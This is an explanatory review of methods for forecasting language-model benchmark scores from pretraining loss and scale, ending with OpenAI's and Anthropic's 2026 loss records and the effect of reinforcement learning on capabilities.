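The usual method has two steps. One formula predicts a loss from the model's size and the amount of training text, as the Chinchilla formula does. Another, normally a logistic curve, converts the loss into a score. The curve is nearly flat where models are guessing, steep in the middle, and nearly flat again as scores approach 100%.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted such a curve for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description:

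$$\text{accuracy} = 0.99 - \frac{0.73}{1 + e^{-12.74(L - 0.77)}}$$

Here $L$ is the task loss, which is the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Suppose that the loss prediction is slightly too high, by 0.02:

| Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy at the true loss | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32.7% | 34.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 67.1% | 4.6 |
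| 0.59 | 92.3% | 93.7% | 1.4 |

The same small error throws off the predicted score about three times as much in the middle of the curve as near the ends. Forecasters are often most interested in the middle, where models go from bad at a task to good at it.

Some curves are much gentler. On CommonsenseQA, a loss error of 0.02 would change the predicted accuracy by at most about 1 point. But a curve can be much steeper, depending on how one measures the loss. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. On PIQA, the test of physical common sense, this loss is 0.69 for a model that is guessing and 0.65 for one with 83% accuracy, so a prediction has to fall within that narrow range to be useful.

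### GPT-4

The best-known successful predictions are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on company code that was not in the training text. OpenAI used a power law in compute plus a constant for the loss that no model can remove, and fitted it to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. The prediction was very accurate.

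The company also predicted scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems. Small models fail most of these on any one attempt, but they occasionally succeed if they get enough attempts. The share of successful attempts is the pass rate. If it rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, an ordinary graph shows almost no progress, but the negative logarithm falls from 6.9 to 4.6. OpenAI found that the average of this logarithm over a set of problems roughly followed a power law in compute $C$:

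$$-\text{mean}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

This approach works only for problems that the smaller models solve at least once, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. It sorted the others into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training finished, extrapolating across a roughly 1,000-fold increase in compute. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

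OpenAI forecast GPT-4's scores in advance, which few other studies have done for a later model. The forecasts are less informative about new abilities because they leave out 15 problems, the ones for which a forecaster would most want a prediction. Outsiders can't repeat the exercise because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute.

OpenAI also gave an example of a score that extrapolation would have predicted wrongly. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to decide whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when a good bet happened to lose or a bad one happened to win. Larger models had done worse on it than smaller ones, presumably because they based their answers on the outcome, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

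### Model ladders

Bhagia and colleagues applied the two-step method to OLMo 2, an open family of models. Their targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. To predict the targets' scores, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models with the same design and mix of text. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained separately on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Training the ladder took $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, just under 1% of the compute for the two targets.

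The table shows how far the predicted accuracy was from the real accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests.

| Test | Questions | Error for 7B model (points) | Error for 13B model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag: plausible continuations | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA: physical common sense | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa: social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
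| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA: elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy: school science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge: harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The errors average about 4 points. On the two ARC tests, the method predicted too high a loss and therefore too low an accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the predicted loss for the smaller target was off by 12%, nearly as much as on ARC-Easy, but the accuracy was off by only about 3 points because the curve relating loss to accuracy is gentle.

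Part of the difficulty is noise, which a forecaster can measure in advance. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied across the last ten saved copies of their largest ladder model. Tests with noisier loss tended to have larger errors when the researchers converted the 7B model's loss into accuracy (a correlation of 0.82).

Predicting scores from loss on general web text instead of loss on the test's own answers reduced the ARC-Challenge error for the 7B model from 10.4 points to 0.9, but raised the HellaSwag error from 1.2 to 3.7. Bhagia and colleagues could see which loss worked better for each test because they had the large models' scores. Someone forecasting a model that didn't exist yet would have had to choose a loss without those scores.

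The same ladder also gave reasonable predictions for a 32-billion-parameter model, using only 0.45% of that model's compute. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

All these results depend on the format of the questions. The researchers gave the model each question without the list of options, measured its loss on each possible answer separately, and counted the answer with the lowest loss as its choice. In the more common format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, and the ladder models were too small to do better than guessing. The 7B model's accuracy in this format rose sharply after about 70,000 training steps, at the same time on every test. The researchers had to use data from the first half of that model's training run to predict its final MMLU score. Their prediction was within 0.3 points, but a developer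 using this method would have to pay for half the training run first.

### Predicting when an ability will appear

If every small model in a ladder is guessing, their scores show no trend to extrapolate. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get some information from such models by fine-tuning them on the task. Fine-tuning lets weaker models beat chance, and using more examples extends this to even weaker ones. One can measure how the point where models start to beat chance shifts as the number of examples shrinks, then extrapolate to the handful that fit in a prompt.

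Like Du and colleagues, they describe the score as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$. They assume that it then rises in a straight line, and that the threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$\text{score} = A \max(E(D) - L,\, 0) + B \qquad E(D) = k (\ln D)^{\alpha} + c$$

$B$ is the score from guessing, $A$ is the slope, and the fit determines the other constants. Snell and colleagues made the fit using saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. When prompted, these copies scored at or near chance. They then checked the predicted threshold against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on MMLU, CommonsenseQA, the GSM8K mathematics problems and CoLA, the grammar test from GLUE.

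On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, which was the criterion for success. This criterion is looser than it sounds, because 0.1 is roughly the difference in loss, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula, between a 3-billion-parameter and a 13-billion-parameter model when both train on a trillion tokens. But many of the predictions were much closer than 0.1.

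A bigger limitation is that the method can predict only a short way ahead. Snell and colleagues removed the strongest models from the fit until the prediction failed, then compared the compute of the best remaining model with that of the first model to show the ability. They could predict the ability across a 4.3-fold gap in compute on MMLU and a 3.9-fold gap on GSM8K, but only 2.3-fold on CoLA and 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA. They point out that these gaps are far smaller than the 1,000-fold gap across which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's coding scores, although OpenAI was predicting performance on problems that its small models could already sometimes solve.

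Snell and colleagues also made one forecast about a model nobody had built. Meta's Llama 2 models solved almost none of the problems in APPS, a difficult programming test. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that a Llama 2 model would begin to succeed at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Later models trained on different text can't test this prediction, because it assumes the same training recipe as Llama 2.

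### Inferring abilities from the scores of existing models

Few researchers can afford to train a ladder of models of increasing size, but they can study the many public models. Some model families, however, get better results than others from the same amount of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore replaced compute with measures of general ability inferred from test scores.

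"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analysed the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best account for the differences between models. One combination, close to an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, so a model that is good at one of these tests is usually good at the others. Adding a second combination that emphasised mathematics and code, and a third that mainly reflected programming, raised the total to about 97%.

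If $S$ is a model's position on these few scales, the method assumes that

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f \qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx \beta \cdot S + \alpha$$

where $C$ is training compute and $p$ is the success rate on some more complicated task. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ turns compute into ability. $\beta$ and $\alpha$ belong to the task and are the same for every family, so researchers can estimate them from all the models at once. With a single scale and $\beta = 2.2$, for example, two equal steps of 1 in $S$ would take the success rate from 10% to 50% to 90%.

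Ruan and colleagues used this to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps. They fitted the formula only to models weaker than GPT-3.5, and the predictions for GPT-4 were accurate. Programming ability mattered most. They also predicted several abilities that supposedly appear suddenly, using only models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

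This is an impressive result, but GPT-4's position on the scales came from its own scores on the simpler benchmarks. The experiment shows that one can predict a model's score on a hard test from its scores on easier ones. To predict the score before the model exists, a forecaster would also have to estimate how efficiently its model family uses compute. GPT-4 had also been out for a year, although Ruan and colleagues publicly registered their formulas so that others could check them on future models.

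A smaller study shows that a forecast can be far off when it treats compute as equivalent across model families. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to predict scores from compute and prompt length, using versions of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. The formula was off by 0.2 points in arithmetic and about 3 in common sense and translation for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It underestimated the common-sense score of Google's Gemma-2-2B by 26 points.

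### Why many predictions fail

The re-analysis by Lourie and colleagues found smooth trends between loss and score for only 18 tasks, 39% of the total, although the studies so far might suggest that scores are usually predictable from loss. A trend counted as smooth if a standard transformation of the loss, such as taking its exponential, made its relationship with the score a straight line.

The choice of text for measuring loss can change the conclusion. In a comparison of models pretrained on C4 and on RedPajama, two large text collections, both groups had the same relationship between loss and HellaSwag score when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which group appeared better.

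Some of the failures may come from the range of models tested rather than from the task. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but did in another group whose losses covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome some of these problems. Their result also conflicts only partly with the ladder study, in which Bhagia and colleagues predicted scores to within about 2 points on only half of their tests, even though they used one training recipe and measured loss on each test's own answers.

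Multiple-choice tests have a further problem, identified by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Loss depends only on the probability of the correct answer, but accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the particular wrong answers on offer. Here is an invented example for one question:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
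|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

A larger model can give the correct answer twice the probability that a smaller model does and still get the question wrong if a wrong answer is still more probable. Wei and colleagues found that wrong answers also become more probable as models grow. The size of this increase varies from question to question, so each step in converting log probabilities into accuracy weakens the relationship with scale.

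The obvious remedy is to use a loss that also accounts for the wrong answers. Bhagia and colleagues tried one, and it made the conversion from loss to accuracy somewhat more reliable. But this loss was harder to predict precisely, and the error in the predicted MMLU accuracy of the 7B model rose from 0.6 points to 9.0.

### Prediction methods from 2026

When no single curve fits every task, one option is to train a neural network to forecast the scores instead of choosing a curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network of this kind, with 19.5 million parameters, trained on 144 public training runs that each had scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 individual tokens. It then predicts the scores for the rest of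 the run.

The network's mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though Hu and colleagues gave the curves the true future loss. However, only the network had the new run's early scores, which seem to explain most of the improvement. On MMLU, the error was 3.6 points for the logistic curve, 2.1 for a version of the network that saw only the early scores, and 2.0 for the full network, which also saw token probabilities. The token probabilities helped more on HellaSwag, where they cut the error from 0.9 points to 0.5.

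The network also predicted scores better than the curves did on model families it had not trained on, including one that isn't a pure transformer. All these runs had already finished. Because the method needs the first fifth of a run to predict the rest, it could help a company decide whether to continue training, but it can't predict the scores of a model that hasn't started training.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested their forecasts on later models. For a given amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models should fall below after any fine-tuning or other adaptation by their developers, rather than predicting a particular model's score. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,400 new ones. For models pretrained with $10^{24}$ operations, the estimated boundary is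 83% on IFEval (following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems.

To see whether such boundaries last, they divided the older models into four periods by date, fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. That is good, though it allows the share above the boundary to double from 2% to 4%. The periods after the first were only three months long, and the check covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had reached, so it did not test whether the boundaries hold for larger models.

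The boundary on scores for the MATH problems kept rising. A related estimate put it at 3% for 13-billion-parameter models at the start of the data and 94% at the end, in March 2026. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecaster who assumed that a model's size would limit its math scores as much as it had in the past would have predicted scores that were far too low.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search for a few underlying abilities. Three combinations of scores again accounted for most of the variation, about 95%, but only the first rose clearly with compute. More compute seems to reliably improve general ability, while the remaining differences between models have other causes.

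Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a better measure than loss. They gave the model a worked solution to a problem and checked, token by token, how well it predicted what came next. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right step when given the earlier ones. They calculated 80 such measures, for example how often the solution's next token was among the model's five most likely predictions, with extra weight on rare tokens or on points where its predictions were uncertain.

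They used four reasoning benchmarks to learn how to combine these measures, then used the combination to rank 18 models on two others. The correlation with the true ranking averaged 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. In a separate experiment, they used early copies of a model to predict its accuracy after 18 times as much training compute, with roughly half the error of other methods. Like Hu and colleagues, they forecast the later part of a known run. The ranking experiment used existing models and predicted their order but not their scores.

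### Hinted scaling laws

Where Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning to get small models off the floor, van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier. They show the model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influences which token comes next. Scores rise smoothly as the hints get bigger, and a bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model. This allows a single formula to cover both:

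$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; \ell + (A - \ell)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

$C$ is the logarithm of compute or model size, $H$ is the size of the hint, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. $F$ is the score of a model that can't do the task, while $\ell$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the curve. The ratio $\beta_2/\beta_1$ converts hint size into an equivalent increase in scale. If a hint helps as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, a small model with that hint shows roughly how a model trained with 100 times the compute would do without it. Setting $H$ to zero gives the prediction for the original test.

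The most impressive result is for GSM8K. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ operations, all of which scored near zero, the method predicted the score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ operations to within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and it was still 12 points too low when the fit included models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations. OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's coding scores also extrapolated over a thousandfold increase in training compute, but it did not start from models that scored so close to zero.

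Across several model families and three benchmarks, the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law. That comparison favours hints somewhat, because van Adrichem and colleagues concentrated on cases in which the small models scored near zero, which leaves an ordinary curve almost nothing to fit. In one case, a curve fitted to only two Qwen2.5 models predicted that a 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The model scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

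All the target models already existed. The GSM8K forecast also relied on a stronger model, a Llama model given the full solution, and such help may not be available for the most advanced models. When the researchers instead used models from the families they were forecasting, the predictions were poor. With one small training run at most compute levels instead of three, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

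### Tasks that don't have a test yet

None of these methods can forecast performance on a task before someone has written problems for it, but they differ in how much data they require. Capability boundaries require the most, because they rely on many models' scores on the same test. The neural predictor worked on 13 tasks that Hu and colleagues had left out of its training, but it still needs the new model's early scores on each task.

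Observational scaling can start with fewer models. Ruan and colleagues estimate that 10 to 20 are enough to fit a formula for a new benchmark. Testing that many models is cheap when the benchmark is a set of exam questions, but it would be expensive for the tests that matter most for safety. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so one attempt by each of 20 such models would cost $60,000 to $100,000.

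Proxy metrics come closest to working for an untested task because they need no scores on it. Someone could write 50 drug discovery problems with worked solutions and rank models on them without running any laboratory experiments. But this assumes the measures that predict success in mathematics, science and programming also work for drug discovery, which Patel and colleagues did not test. The solutions in their ranking experiments came from three strong AI models, not from human experts. If neither people nor models could solve a problem, there would be no solution or hints to use.

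A forecaster worried about a particular ability can at least write the problems and solutions early. Then, while every model still fails, hints or fine-tuning can give some indication of how far away success is.

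## Loss curves from the labs and the effect of reinforcement learning

OpenAI and Anthropic published the pretraining losses of their leading models in late 2026, less than two weeks apart. AI companies rarely release such data, so earlier studies of loss and ability mostly used small research models or large ones that were several years old. The new figures suggest that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's abilities while pretraining loss stays the same, so a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed much of the progress of 2024 and 2025.

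### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training text. The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and a Chinese report on both companies' data, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). For reasoning models such as o1, the table gives the loss of the underlying base model.

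| Model | Release | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Internal model | Unreleased (November 2026) | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Nearly all the improvement in loss came at the start and end of the record. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, GPT-5.2 had a loss close to that of GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months after GPT-4.5, had a similar loss to it.

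Pachocki argues that loss is central to understanding progress in AI. In his view, modern AI's seemingly separate techniques for different abilities mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one compressor on a very large body of data. Compression and prediction are equivalent because a token that the model gave probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 works out at 1.43 bits per token, and the loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra's base model works out at 1.10. If the tokens are the same, Astra's base model could store OpenAI's code in 23% less space than GPT-3.5 could.

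机器之心 also summarises the practical arguments for using loss. It expresses broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. It might give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki wants companies to set common limits based partly on loss, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

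According to overfeed.news, Pachocki wrote in a post that a model with a loss of about 0.76 was the one that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and predicted further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. The link between the 0.76 loss and the mathematics results was made after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for exam questions was also identified after the fact.

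### The change of pace in 2026

Cotra and Denain plotted OpenAI's losses against release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on METR's later work, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the older slope, is so small. With the newer slope fixed at 0.156, an older slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of 4, and an older slope of 0.016 gives a ratio of 10. The older slope also averages two different periods, since loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then by less than 0.01 between GPT-4 and o3. Whichever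 ratio is used, loss clearly fell much faster in 2026 than in the two years before.

A standard scaling law would instead predict a slowdown. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable part of the loss shrinks by the same percentage, so the loss falls by less each year. An acceleration therefore requires faster growth in compute, a better training recipe, or a change in how the company measures loss. The chart doesn't show which of these caused it, because it plots loss against time. Raschka would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

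GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.06 to 0.08 above the range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, OpenAI's released models would enter and cross that range in about five to six months, in the spring of 2027. If it falls by 0.022 a year, they would take about three to four years. The forecast therefore depends on whether the cause of the acceleration will last.

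### Anthropic's loss record

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered Pachocki with Anthropic's own figures. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The table gives the losses that 机器之心 listed alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

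| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
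| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

Each company used its own code and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the loss curves but not their heights. Claude 1 did not predict text three times better than GPT-3.5, despite the difference in height between their curves.

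Anthropic's loss curve bends less than OpenAI's. Loss fell by about 0.017 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.031 a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the newest internal model. These rough comparisons between end points suggest that the decline sped up less than twofold. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two curves may differ partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

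Over a longer period, the two companies' losses fell by surprisingly similar percentages. OpenAI's fell by 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's by 15% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2, over roughly the same time. Measuring loss in a different unit wouldn't change these percentages, but they depend on how predictable each company's code is, so the match could be partly luck.

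### Possible causes of the break

OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. Suppose a model's loss on a passage totals 227.5 over 250 tokens, an average of 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 240 tokens, a model that predicts it equally well averages 0.95. Real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore be missing from the curve, which would make the older trend look too flat and the ratio too high. The switch could not explain a fall that began almost two years later, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

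OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Random error is not a very good explanation, because every model was tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample would affect them all. A more serious possibility is that newer models trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's sample. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that improves pretraining. A larger share could reduce loss on code much more than loss on other text. Anthropic's curve can't rule this out, since Anthropic also measured loss on code, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A second curve measured on ordinary prose would help test this possibility.

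**Recovery from failed pretraining runs.** A comment in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all that research together and use computing power it had not been able to use well before. gw estimates that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so there was time for at least one more big run.

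This explanation fits the flat stretch before the break, the date of the break, and the similar overall falls at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also implies that the new slope is temporary, because loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare compute.

Kaplan attributes recent gains mainly to better methods. According to Anthropic figures also reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far less. A company that improves its models this much without an enormous training run has probably found better training methods, although it still needs a lot of compute for experiments and for producing training data.

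It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement in methods came from AI doing the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on AECI had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI was probably responsible for much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public data also allow other readings, and *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits them with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one.

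Recovery is the simplest explanation for the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve, and better methods probably helped both companies. Pachocki's post says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. That is a prediction, so it doesn't suggest that such an avalanche caused the break in early 2026.

### How the reinforcement learning stage works

For a problem with a checkable answer, a simple version of the reinforcement learning stage has four steps:

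1. The model writes several attempts, say eight, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives each correct answer a score of 1 and each wrong one a score of 0.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average score. If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in the attempts with positive numbers become more likely and those in the others become less likely.

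In symbols, with $r_i$ the score of attempt $y_i$, $\bar{r}$ the average score and $p(y_i)$ the probability that the model gave to the whole attempt, the weights move in the direction

$$\sum_i (r_i - \bar{r})\, \nabla \ln p(y_i)$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the change in the weights that would raise $\ln p(y_i)$ fastest. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every $r_i - \bar{r}$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. So the most useful problems are those the model can already solve sometimes.

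If a model solves more problems when it works through intermediate steps or checks its answer, reinforcement learning makes those habits more common, without anyone having to write out reasoning for the model to imitate. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

Reinforcement learning doesn't change the pretraining loss, which is measured on the base model before this stage. Giving the model time to reason doesn't lower its perplexity either, according to Pachocki's post. A model can use 5,000 tokens to work out a proof, but the loss measures how well it predicts each next token of a fixed text without reasoning first.

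Microsoft (2026) designed the reinforcement learning process for its model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce steady gains over many thousands of steps. The gains are log-linear, meaning that each doubling of steps adds about the same amount to the score. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds 3 points, the next 3 points take about 2,000 more steps. Microsoft's charts cover competition mathematics, hard programming problems and repairs to real software. A forecaster could extrapolate such a curve, but it doesn't measure pretraining loss, and the next company may use a different process.

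### Similar losses and different scores

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are the best example of progress that loss doesn't capture. The AECI scores in the next table come from Anthropic's data, as 机器之心 reports them. The last column gives public ECI scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Model | Loss | AECI | Public ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
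| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by only 0.002 and AECI rose by 22 points. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and AECI rose by 10 points. So pretraining raised the index, but reinforcement learning and the long reasoning that came with it raised it more than twice as much, with almost no change in loss. A forecaster who ranked the models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 well ahead of o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower on AECI.

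The comparison holds on the public ECI as well as on Anthropic's version of the index. On the public ECI, the 90% intervals for o3 (145.3 to 148.5) and GPT-4.5 (134.9 to 139.4) don't overlap. The Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale, gaining 10.5 AECI points between versions 3.5 and 3.7 with no change in loss.

These are still not controlled experiments. OpenAI's reasoning models also use many more tokens for each answer, so part of the gain comes from using more compute on each question. Reinforcement learning trained the models to use those tokens well, which makes it difficult to separate its effect from that of the extra compute. Two base models with the same average loss can also differ in what they predict well.

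Loss and AECI moved together much more closely in 2026. Across Anthropic's three internal models, loss fell from 0.238 to 0.231 to 0.225 as AECI rose from 175.8 to 181.8 to 186.3. But Fable 5.2, with almost the same loss as the August internal model, scored 3.6 points higher. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

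### Kaplan's objections to a limit based on loss

The gains from reinforcement learning are Kaplan's first reason for doubting that loss can serve as a limit. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

A limit would also give companies a reason to make their pretraining loss look worse, which is easy to do. 机器之心 lists several ways from Kaplan's post. A company could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, use a method that doesn't optimise next-token loss, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. The final product might be just as good, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure would hardly hurt the company. To lower its ECI score, however, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about it. Forecasters have probably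 been able to trust loss figures so far because companies used them for their own planning, but a binding limit could make later figures incomparable with earlier ones.

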